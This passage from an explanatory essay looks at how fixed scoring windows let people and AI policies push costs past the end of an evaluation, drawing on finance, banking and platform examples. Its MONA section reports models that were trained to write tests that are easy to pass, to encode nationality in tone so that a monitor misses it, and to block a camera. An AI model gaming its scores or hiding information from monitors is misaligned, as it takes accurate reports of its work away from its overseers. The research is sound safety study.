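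In one reported case, a problem with an agent's repair went undetected through two scored tasks. The agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had solved this with a definition that covered the whole file, but the agent corrected only the lines its task used. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code from the developers that relied on their definition, and eight of ten tests failed. The failure depended partly on combining the agent's repair with code that other people had written to work with a different repair, which also happens in shared projects.

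First scores are still a good guide to which agent will do better later. In Pan and colleagues' results, the two weakest combinations of system and model solved 14% and 30% of first tasks, and kept 0% and 7% of the sequences fully working to the end. The two strongest solved 52% and 53%, and kept 24% and 20% working. Shen and colleagues stress that their ranking changes when agents have to keep their own code, with Opus 4.6 dropping from first place to third, but across all 13 agents the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.90. A high first score can still be a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed over a whole sequence, and some faults appear only as tasks accumulate. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which covers 320 successive requests to extend 32 web applications, runtime errors became more frequent as the requests added up, although the applications seldom failed to build.

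None of these studies compares an agent trained to pass tests at submission with the same agent before that training. Pan and colleagues use the developers as their baseline, and Orlanski and colleagues use public projects. The evidence on code therefore shows that agents leave behind problems that a single score doesn't fully measure, but it can't show that training on test results delayed those problems until after scoring.

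### Short and long online experiments

Online platforms usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Most of these tests last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what specialists from 15 platforms and four universities know about whether these results last. In three of the published cases it cites, the measured effect changed sign as the experiment went on.

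| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking | Activity up after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

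Facebook's test of its quality measures is the clearest of these, because the company assigned users at random and kept the groups apart for two years. Most of the effect came from removing the measures against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to carry adverts. Clickbait gets a click today but runs down the user's goodwill, so they visit less later. A test that ended after a month would have favoured the version without the quality measures.

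An experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests how such a reversal can happen. When Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, users put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A score based on the number of searches could have gone up at first.

The effects of advertising tend to change in size over time more than in direction. On the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Google also found that users' learned responses to adverts on phones kept growing after many weeks. An early test would therefore understate the cost of extra adverts, and a company could approve them because the immediate revenue exceeded the early cost, even if it fell short of the eventual one.

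Effects can also fade. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with reminder videos in which the increase in app use shrank from 2.07% in the first period to 0.85% in the seventh. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft application that showed some users a special page after an update. Those users viewed significantly fewer pages in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third. The early result would have exaggerated the harm, so a short window can lead evaluators to reject a harmless change as well as approve a harmful one.

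Participants in the workshop agreed that reversals are rare and that publications overstate how common they are, because surprising results get more attention. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to earn more from players of online games.

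That agreement rate is less reassuring for the changes a platform adopts. Five per cent of 200 tests is ten disagreements. If only 20 changes had qualified for launch after two weeks, all ten disagreements could be among them, and half the launches would be mistakes. The overall agreement rate would still be 95%, because the two-week and two-month results would match for the 180 rejected changes. Two months is also too short to reveal a reversal like the one in Facebook's notification experiment, which took up to a year.

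The randomised cases come closer than the coding studies to showing that selection can push problems past the end of the scoring window. Facebook compared nearly the same ranking system with and without its quality measures, so the later loss of activity was due to removing them, and anyone choosing by a one-month score would have removed them. But both versions were products of long optimisation, and Facebook removed the measures as an experiment, not because a short test had favoured doing so. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often platforms have launched harmful changes because of short tests.

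## Do people and firms shift risk past the date on which they are judged?

Studies of deployed AI systems seldom compare policies selected for different scores. Economists who study people can make such comparisons more often, because bonus dates and reporting rules differ between firms and countries. The clearest results come from salespeople and banks. The evidence on fund managers and chief executives is older and better known, but economists still disagree about it.

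### Fund managers at mid-year

Many fund managers compete for a bonus that depends on their rank at the end of the calendar year. In a typical scheme, described in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a manager in the top quarter of comparable funds gets a bonus equal to a full year's salary, one in the next quarter gets half as much, and one below the median gets nothing. A manager who is behind in the summer therefore has an incentive to take more risk, since a gain could earn a bonus and finishing last brings the same bonus of zero as finishing just below the median.

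*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested whether American growth funds with poor returns early in the year took more risk later in it. For each year, it divided a sample of 334 funds at the median return up to July, and again at the median change in volatility from the first part of the year to the second. If early returns have no influence on later risk, 25% of all funds should be losers, meaning funds with below-median returns, that also have an above-median change in volatility. The actual share was 22.43% in 1980–82 but 31.22% in 1989–91, according to *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking* (Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, 2001). In the later period, then, about 62% of the losers had an above-median change in volatility, instead of the expected 50%. Brown and colleagues attributed the increase to the growth of the industry and to investors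 paying more attention to rankings.

Other economists soon questioned the measurements. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, which give a poor estimate of a fund's volatility. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) used daily returns, and the effect disappeared. Goriaev and colleagues objected that the original test treats funds as independent, although many hold similar shares and rise and fall together. In their sample of 811 funds, the standard test significantly supported the theory in five years and significantly contradicted it in four. Once they allowed for the correlation between funds, only one year out of 19 was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce.

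The way the test sorts funds can also create the effect. In a rising market, for example, funds that happen to be unusually risky in the first half of the year are more likely to be ahead in July. If their risk then returns to normal, the leaders seem to have become cautious, although nobody has changed strategy. *Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz, 2012) corrected for this bias and still found that managers who were behind raised their risk in the second half.

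The most recent large test suggests that the effect comes from leaders reducing risk, not from trailing funds increasing it. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) used daily data from 1999 to 2022 to compare funds at both ends of the ranking with those in the middle. Leaders cut their annualised volatility by 0.421% after June, and trailing funds cut theirs by 0.337%. The gap is in the direction that Brown and colleagues reported, but it is less than 0.1%.

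In a model by Chen and colleagues, a leader with several rivals protects a lead only if it is large, because at least one rival will probably get lucky and overcome a small lead. The data fit the model, since a fund that was 10% ahead of the fund at the 80th percentile at mid-year reduced its volatility by 6.31%. The reduction was also greater when Chen and colleagues measured the lead in November rather than July, as one would expect if the approaching year-end were the cause. Their model doesn't explain why trailing funds also became more careful, but they suggest that managers with poor results were afraid of losing their jobs.

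Even if trailing managers were proven to gamble, their gambles would not move risk past the year-end. A manager who takes a large position in October has usually caught up or fallen further behind by December. Investors bear any loss, and the manager doesn't share it because the bonus can't fall below zero, so the manager has limited liability without any delay in the loss.

### Fees for a hidden risk

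A hedge fund manager typically receives a yearly fee of 1–2% of the money in the fund and 20% of any return above a benchmark. Foster and Young (2008) point out in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a poor year does not usually reduce the fees from earlier good years. They also note that many funds tell investors how much they gained or lost, but not how they made those gains or losses.

*Hedge Funds The Sting Is in the Tail*, by Foster and Young in Project Syndicate, describes an invented manager called Oz, who has $100 million from investors and no talent for investing. Oz puts the money into US Treasury bills that yield 4% and sells 100 million options against them at ten cents each. Each option pays $1 if a certain stock-market event happens within the year. The event has a probability of 10%, so the price is fair. Oz buys more Treasury bills with the $10 million from this sale and sells another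 10 million options for $1 million, which pays his expenses.

Oz charges 2% of the fund and 20% of any return above 4%. The table shows the results after one year, in millions of dollars, assuming he takes the 2% even after a disaster.

| | No event (90%) | Event (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund before payments | 115.4 | 115.4 | 115.4 |
| Paid to option holders | 0 | 110 | 11 |
| Fees, including expenses | 4.3 | 2 | 4.1 |
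| Left for investors | 111.1 | 3.4 | 100.3 |
| Same money in Treasury bills | 104 | 104 | 104 |

Brookings' *Hedge Fund Wizards* calculates that in nine years out of ten, Oz appears to be an excellent manager, returning 11% after fees and keeping more than $3 million for himself. On average, his investors earn about 0.3% and would do better to buy the Treasury bills themselves. Econbrowser's *Earning excess returns* quotes a version in which the fund runs for five years, with a 59% chance that the event never happens in that time. If a thousand managers each sold options on a different event, about 590 would have a perfect five-year record, and an investor who chose funds by their record would choose from that group.

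The loss in this example is rare, but it can't occur after the year ends, because all the options expire then and leave the fund with no outstanding liability. An investor could have found the risk on the first day by reading the option contracts, which is why the abstract of *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) emphasises disclosure. The paper proves that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and that postponing bonuses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

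The proof shows that an unskilled manager can earn high fees this way, but not how many do. Counting them would require position data that many funds keep private.

### Chief executives in their final years

A chief executive who will retire in two years may never see the profits from research that takes ten. American accounting rules generally require firms to deduct research spending from the same year's profit, whereas firms spread the cost of a new factory over many years. Cutting research is therefore a quick way to raise a final bonus that depends on profit.

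Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives*, found that chief executives in research-heavy industries spent less on research in their final years in office. The cuts were smaller when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares, whose price depends partly on what buyers expect after the executive leaves. Dechow and Sloan found no sign that poor results explained the cuts. They also found no matching fall in investments whose cost is spread over several years in the accounts, which a firm short of money would probably have cut too.

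Gibbons and Murphy also expected chief executives to cut spending on research and advertising in their final years, but *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* reports that this spending tends to be largest then. Murphy and Zimmerman argued in 1993 that poor performance explained the cuts that others had found, and in 2011 Cazier found no cuts before retirement. These comparisons can't settle whether executives cut spending because they are about to leave, since retirement dates aren't random and a failing company may lose its chief executive and its research budget for the same reason.

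Company boards may also prevent the cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* cites a 2004 study by Cheng, who found that compensation committees adjust executives' pay as they near retirement, which deters them from cutting research. If many boards do this, average research spending could stay level even though executives have an incentive to cut it. Boards can do this because research spending is public.

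In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, cited in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, 78% of executives said they would give up a project that was worthwhile in the long term if it made the company miss its earnings target. Their answers concern earnings targets in general, so they don't show that executives become more short-sighted near retirement.

### Discounts at the end of the quarter

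Software salespeople have much shorter windows, and the evidence about them is stronger. Many earn an accelerating commission, whose rate rises with their total sales in the quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who closes two $1 million deals earns $100,000 if they close in separate quarters and $200,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson therefore gains by offering the second customer a 10% discount to sign before the quarter ends. The discount reduces the commission by only $15,000, to $185,000, but the company loses $100,000 in revenue and pays $85,000 more in commission than if the deals had closed separately.

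Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor of business software with such a scheme. Salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them financially, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. The incentive varied from quarter to quarter while the scheme stayed the same, so a general habit of giving discounts would not explain why prices followed the salesperson's commission.

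The result comes from one company, but it gives a direct estimate of the cost of this behaviour. When salespeople bring a sale forward, they lose the chance to sell to a customer who might have paid more next quarter. They would have little reason to do this under a flat commission, even with the same quarterly deadline, because their deals would earn the same commission whenever they closed.

### Banks that shrink for the reporting date

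Regulators require banks to report a *leverage ratio*, which is a bank's capital divided by its total exposures. As the European Central Bank (ECB) explains, a bank can improve the ratio by raising more capital or by reducing its exposures, and some banks reduce their exposures only at the end of each quarter. The easiest exposures to reduce are repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities. Many last only a few days, so a bank can let them expire before the reporting date and enter new ones afterwards.

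The benefit depends on how the regulator calculates the ratio. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and exposures of 100, for a ratio of 4%. If it cuts exposures to 80 for one day, a snapshot on that day gives a ratio of 5%, but an average over a 90-day quarter gives 4.01%.

According to American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*, the United States and the United Kingdom judge banks on daily averages, while France, Germany and Switzerland use figures from the end of the period. Banks from both groups of countries borrow in the American repo market, so researchers can compare their behaviour on the same dates. In one such comparison, summarised by Crane Data, a firm that tracks money-market funds, the American dealer firms owned by foreign banks reduced their repo borrowing at the end of the quarter, while those owned by US banks did not. Finadium, a consultancy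 on securities lending, quotes the reduction as about $170 billion each quarter. The whole market shrank by less than half that amount during the turmoil of 2008.

The comparison isn't a true experiment, because banks weren't assigned to countries at random and foreign banks differ from American ones in other ways. Taxes and customer demand can also affect banks' activity at the end of the year. The ECB found that year-end repo volumes at 23 large European banks were sometimes more than 20% below third-quarter levels, and noted that a seasonal fall in demand could be part of the reason.

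However, two findings from another ECB study, *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, make the reporting rule a more likely cause. Repo borrowing fell because banks wanted to borrow less rather than because lenders offered less. Banks with below-median leverage ratios, which had the most to gain from improving them, also cut their repos more than other banks.

American banks have a different reason to shrink on certain dates. Jaafar (2022), in *Persistency of window dressing practices in the U.S. repo markets*, found that strictly applying the newer international rules removes the incentive to shrink to improve the leverage ratio. Banks still shrink because doing so lowers their deposit insurance premiums, which are calculated separately.

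These reductions can do harm even though they are temporary. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that banks might meet the leverage requirement only four times a year. In the comparison Crane Data summarises, the foreign dealers mainly gave up loans backed by government securities, so the remaining loans had riskier collateral on average. According to BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades*, the European Parliament proposed that large banks should report averages. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, chose to require more disclosure instead, according to the consultancy FedFin.

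Averaging helps here because the exposures are visible on all the other days of the quarter. It would not help with Oz's options, because the average loss over 364 days without a loss is also zero.

### The last round of a repeated game

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the final date and watch people face it many times. They usually use the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In one experiment, more than 200 students played between 20 and 30 repeated games. Most settled on a rule such as "cooperate until round 8, then cheat", and started cheating earlier in the game as they gained experience.

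This creeping backwards, or *unravelling*, is too slow for short experiments to show where it ends. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* followed 94 people as they played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The typical round in which someone first cheated moved earlier for several days, then settled after about a week. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", and the paper credits them with keeping cooperation going among the rest.

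The payoffs matter as well as the number of rounds. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, analysed earlier experiments together and ran a new one. They found that the details of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, although backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of these games. They also say that earlier evidence was inconclusive about whether experience reduces cooperation.

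Learning can therefore spread a terminal effect to earlier rounds, even when the final round stays the same. An experimenter who tested only beginners would underestimate how early experienced players stop cooperating, while one who relied on backward induction would expect cooperation to disappear.

### From people to AI policies

The bank comparison applies most directly to AI, because a score taken on a single date works the same way for a bank and a program. An agent judged on its cash balance on day 500 gains from selling its last stock. If it were judged instead on its average net worth over the whole run, with stock valued at cost, cancelling its last orders would barely change its score. An experimenter could therefore keep the end date fixed, change only the scoring rule, and see whether the agent still runs down its stock.

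Careers probably make people more cautious than a trained model would be. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* reports that younger managers, whose jobs are more sensitive to poor results, hold more conventional portfolios and take less of the risk that comes from their own choice of shares. Losing a job would cost them income for years after the current bonus. Developers can withdraw a model that performs badly, but that possibility doesn't affect training that counts only the score of each episode.

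Reputation can reduce or increase the incentive to shift risk past the evaluation date. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers*, estimate that for the average hedge fund, the incentive from attracting new money is at least 1.4 times as large as the incentive from performance fees and the managers' own stakes combined. This encourages managers to protect their reputations, but because investors judge reputation largely by past returns, it also increases what someone like Oz can earn. An AI agent that customers choose by its benchmark results is in a similar position.

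The law also restrains people in a way that it can't restrain a program. A fund manager who lies to investors risks prison, whereas a court can punish only the people or company responsible for an AI agent. The human evidence is also harder to interpret because people may make less effort at the end of a year or a long experiment simply from fatigue, which can't explain why a program changes its behaviour on the last day.

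People also get few chances to learn from endings. A fund manager may see thirty year-ends in a career, and the most experienced players in the laboratory played 400 final rounds. Training can put a model through many thousands of episodes and reinforce whatever raised its final score in each. It could therefore teach the model ways to raise its score near the end of an episode that most people would never discover, and it could weaken any habit of cooperation the model had learned from human writing.

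## How long must a window be, and how can one check?

Lengthening the scoring window only partly remedies a terminal effect. In the 30-day example, a loss arrives 10 days after the choice that caused it, so the planner avoids the risk for the first 20 days and takes it on the last 10. With a 90-day window, it avoids the risk for 80 days and still takes it on the last 10.

| Window | Days on which the planner takes the risk | Score | Expected loss after the end | That loss per day of the window |
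|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | All 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 days | All 10 | 15 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 30 days | Last 10 | 35 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 90 days | Last 10 | 95 | 10 | 0.11 |

A longer window makes the effect a smaller share of the score but doesn't remove it. That may be enough for comparing policies, because the late risks add 5 points however long the window is. A rival policy that never takes the risk and earns 1.1 points a day loses by 33 points to 35 over 30 days, but wins by 99 to 95 over 90 days.

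Dilution does not help someone who has to survive the losses. If each loss were 1,000 instead of 10, and one loss were enough to bankrupt a firm, the firm would have a 65% chance of failing within ten days of the end of either test.

The lag sets the minimum useful length. A window of ten days or fewer counts none of the losses, so the planner takes the risk every day. A policy that cannot tell the date needs a longer window still, because it has to choose between always taking the risk and never taking it. Always taking it gains 0.5 a day and costs 1 for each expected loss that arrives in time, so it gets the better score until the window reaches 20 days, twice the lag. In general, if the risky action gains g a day, causes an expected loss of d and has a lag of L days, always taking it wins on any window shorter than

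d × L / (d − g).

If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the window must exceed 100 days. If d is 100, slightly more than ten days is enough. Lengthening a window therefore exposes very harmful policies first and nearly harmless ones last. Jarne Ornia and colleagues reach a similar approximation for agents close to bankruptcy. The closer two actions are in their chance of keeping the agent solvent, the more rounds it takes for the safer one to become the better choice.

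### The share of costs that a window counts

Real lags vary. Let F(k) be the share of costs that arrive within k days of the action that causes them. On day t of a window of T days, T − t days remain, so a cost caused that day counts with probability F(T − t). If a policy causes costs at a steady rate and does not react to the window, then

counted share = (1/T) × the sum of F(T − t) over all days t from 1 to T.

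With a fixed lag of ten days, a 30-day window counts 67% of the costs and a 90-day window counts 89%. Once the window is at least as long as the longest lag, the uncounted share is the average lag divided by the window length, T. Counting 95% of the costs therefore requires a window 20 times as long as the average lag, or 200 days in this example.

Averages can mislead when some lags are very long. Suppose half of all costs arrive the next day and half arrive after 200 days. A 30-day window counts 48% of them and a 90-day window counts 49%. An evaluator who tripled the window and saw little change in the daily result might conclude that the shorter window was long enough, even though both windows miss about half the costs.

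The score counts a smaller share of an optimised policy's losses than the formula predicts, because the policy causes them when the score is least likely to count them. The planner in the example causes all its losses in the last ten days, so the score includes none of them whether the window is 30 or 90 days. If the lag is equally likely to be any number of days from 1 to 20, the formula gives 65% for a 30-day window, but the score counts only 22.5% of the planner's losses.

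A policy may also be able to choose how long its losses are delayed. Suppose the planner has another risky action, which earns 1.4 immediately and carries the same chance of the same loss, but 100 days later. The planner then takes this action on every day when a loss from the original risk would arrive in time to count. This leaves expected losses of 30 uncounted over a 30-day window and 90 over a 90-day window, so the longer window triples the hidden loss without reducing it per day.

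The window must therefore be at least as long as the longest lag the policy can reach. Records of past lags may not include that lag if they come from policies that were not optimised for the score.

### Policies that differ only after the end

No amount of data from inside a window can distinguish two policies whose results differ only after it. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for programs that learn from short segments of a fixed record of past behaviour. In one example, an agent goes left or right, passes through a long series of identical steps, and at the end receives a reward of 1 if it went left or 0 if it went right. The program is trained only on segments from the middle, which are the same after either choice, so it cannot reliably learn to go left even with unlimited data.

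Another of their examples works like the thirty-day one. A greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each step but triggers a penalty after the window. The penalty has no upper limit, so the policy with the best score can be arbitrarily bad.

The proofs are short because Nidadala and Guthi built the examples so that the segments leave out the decisive evidence. The proofs establish a limit on learning from those segments, but an evaluator may have other evidence. For example, someone who reads an underpriced flood policy can predict the spring claims without waiting for them.

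### What longer tests cost

A longer window reduces the role of luck within a run. A policy that always takes the risk has a 39% chance of outscoring one that always plays safe in a single 30-day run, and a 9% chance in a 90-day run. But a fixed budget allows only a third as many 90-day runs as 30-day runs, and something that affects a whole run, such as an unusual market, averages out only over many runs.

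Long tasks are also hard to build. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so it has to build new ones as agents improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for recent models more precise, but still only about one task in seven is that long. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity can delay its measurements or make it skip a model.

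Those hours cover only the work itself. A test that also followed the consequences of a finished task would take longer still.

Training on longer examples has drawbacks too. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained small coding agents to imitate a stronger model and varied how much of each recorded example they used. Agents trained on the first 12,000 tokens solved 29 test tasks after 35 hours of training, while those trained on the first 16,000 solved 26 after 51 hours. Dang and colleagues attribute this to greater variation in the later parts of the examples, which makes them harder to learn from a limited number. The experiment concerns imitation, not scoring, but any learner probably has similar difficulty with late results, since more has happened between the action and the result.

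### Token caps

A token limit is also a scoring window, and it can hide successes as well as harms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says evaluators limit steps, tokens, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently this made little difference because many models stopped improving early in a run. But AISI found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber-security tasks.

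AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on software tasks by about 25%. It also reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on 14-hour tasks. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

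*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares seven benchmarks and finds large gains still available from more tokens in mathematics, academic questions and cyber security, but much smaller ones on two software tests and HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The 25% improvement on software is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, so it may partly reflect a starting budget lower than published tests use.

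AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising. This is a reasonable test of whether a window is long enough to measure ability, but it can't show that the window is long enough to measure harm, because a patient could follow bad advice for months after the model's score on medical questions had levelled off. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends an evaluation when its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but a stable estimate can still omit all the harm that occurs after a run.

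### Predicting late results from early ones

When later results take too long to observe, an evaluator can try to predict them from early ones, called *surrogates*. For example, doctors who test cancer drugs often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They use two sets of data. An experiment shows how a programme changes early results, and separate records show how early results relate to the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is

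E[long-term outcome | early results, starting characteristics],

estimated from the records. The difference in the index between people in the programme and people outside it then estimates the programme's long-term effect.

They tried this on a job-training programme in California. For one location, Riverside, they set aside the long-term results and predicted them using records from three other locations. With only the first six quarters of Riverside's results, their estimate came close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, and its standard errors were 35% smaller.

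The method relies on three assumptions. The comparison within the experiment must be fair, as it is under random assignment. The programme must affect the long-term outcome only through the early results that the index includes, which is called *surrogacy*. The early results must also predict the outcome equally well in the experiment and in the records, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They note that surrogacy can't be tested with the two sets of data alone. They could check it in California only because somebody had followed the participants for nine years.

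Optimising for the index can break these assumptions. Suppose in past records, people with a job in the sixth quarter went on to work in 60% of later quarters, and people without one in 30%. A programme that raises sixth-quarter employment by 10 percentage points should raise later employment by 3 points. Now suppose the programme's funding depends on the index, so its managers pay employers to keep trainees until the sixth quarter ends. The index still predicts a gain of 3 points, but the real gain may be zero. Surrogacy fails here because trainees with subsidised jobs have worse prospects than others employed in that quarter.

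The Riverside result does not test this danger, because nobody designed that programme to raise the index. The shopping chatbots described earlier are a closer case. They were trained on immediate ratings, a surrogate for how well a purchase turns out, and this training raised satisfaction while true utility fell.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term outcomes in several studies. For an optimised policy, the library would also need to record what people had selected for when they produced the data. An evaluator could then keep tracking some of the policies that score highest on the surrogate index, and stop using the index when their long-term results fall short of its predictions.

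### Three checks

The most direct check is to continue a run after scoring stops. The evaluator should hand control to a standard policy when the window closes, so that losses from earlier decisions are not confused with new mistakes. In the thirty-day example, a safe policy that took over on day 31 would earn 10 by day 40, but the planner's earlier risks would cause an average loss of 10. An evaluator can miss this loss in a single run, but could estimate it from ten runs with a standard error of about 3.

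The continuation must not count toward the score. If the evaluator starts choosing policies by their results on day 40, day 40 becomes the new end of the window, and a planner that can predict this will take its risks from day 31.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues varied the announced end in a small experiment with their coin game, in which a silver coin always pays $1 and a gold coin wins or loses $10. They told five language models that they had $1 and either three or ten rounds to play. With ten rounds, all five chose silver first. With three rounds, the models designed to reason at length (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) switched to gold, the better choice in the shorter game. When the researchers told these models to answer quickly, they chose silver even with three rounds.

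Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these as illustrations, not statistics, and one of the answers shows why a single change of choice is weak evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro capped the possible loss at its remaining money when it analysed three rounds, but counted the full $10 loss in the last round when it analysed ten. If it had used its ten-round method for three rounds, it would have chosen silver both times. Its choice changed with the number of rounds at least partly because it had described the game differently. Repeated runs at several lengths would show whether the switch is consistent.

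Plotting exposure against time remaining also helps. *Exposure* is the expected later loss from what the policy does each day, whether or not any loss has arrived. For the thirty-day planner, it is zero until ten days remain and then 1 a day. The width of that step shows the lag. Plotting losses as they arrive would show nothing, because none arrives before the window ends.

The checks work best together, since different policies can look the same on one of them.

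| Behaviour in a 30-day run | Expected losses in the ten days after it | When the announced end moves to day 40 | Exposure against time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky in the last ten days | 10 | Risk starts on day 31 | Rises when ten days remain in both runs |
| Risky from day 21 because of the date | 10 | Risk still starts on day 21 | Rises with ten days left in one run and twenty in the other |
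| Risky every day | 10 | Nothing changes | Always 1 |

The policy that is always risky passes the test of moving the end, even though it may have been selected because the window was short. Its exposure is high but constant, so an evaluator would notice the risk only by comparing the policy with another. The result is also ambiguous for a policy that starts taking risks on day 21 regardless of the announced end. If all its training runs lasted 30 days, it may have learned to respond to the day number instead of the time left. To find out, the evaluator would have to retrain it on runs of a different length.

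Measuring exposure also requires a list of actions that can cause later harm, with an estimate of the harm from each. The list will be incomplete if a policy finds an unexpected way to defer harm. Continuing the run can reveal such harm without a list, but only if the continuation lasts longer than the harm takes to appear.

### The case for a shorter horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recommend the opposite change for training very capable future systems. In *MONA*, they argue that an agent trained on results far in the future can learn plans that people don't understand and therefore can't judge. They focus on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. A longer horizon allows more of these strategies.

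MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the immediate reward plus the expected rewards from all later steps. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

choose the action with the highest immediate reward + approval.

The agent is trained only on the current step, although the overseer looks ahead when judging it. The agent can still try to mislead the overseer about that step, but it gains nothing by preparing to mislead it about a later one.

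Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a small language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

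In another setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did no better than it could have without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect it.

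The remaining experiment varied the horizon directly. In a simple grid world, an agent is meant to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two blocks. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead did the task properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

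In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the actual result when a fixed copy of a model finished the task, instead of on the overseer's forecast. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the copy's decisions depended on it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore object to training on hindsight, the method Liang and colleagues used with the shopping chatbots, because it lets real outcomes back into the reward.

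These experiments support the mechanism more than its importance in practice. The researchers put a trick in each setting, used only two steps in the language-model tasks, and instructed the programming model to write bad code so that training could improve it. They also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach agents to collude, but the agents never settled on collusion, so MONA had nothing to prevent.

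Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it may stop an agent from learning good strategies that surprise people. They also give an example where looking two steps ahead produces a worse total than looking one step ahead, so a shorter horizon does not always reduce performance.

### Planning briefly and watching for longer

The arguments for longer windows and for MONA conflict less than they seem to. MONA shortens the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead training makes an agent optimise, and an evaluator can do that while still watching the results for a long time.

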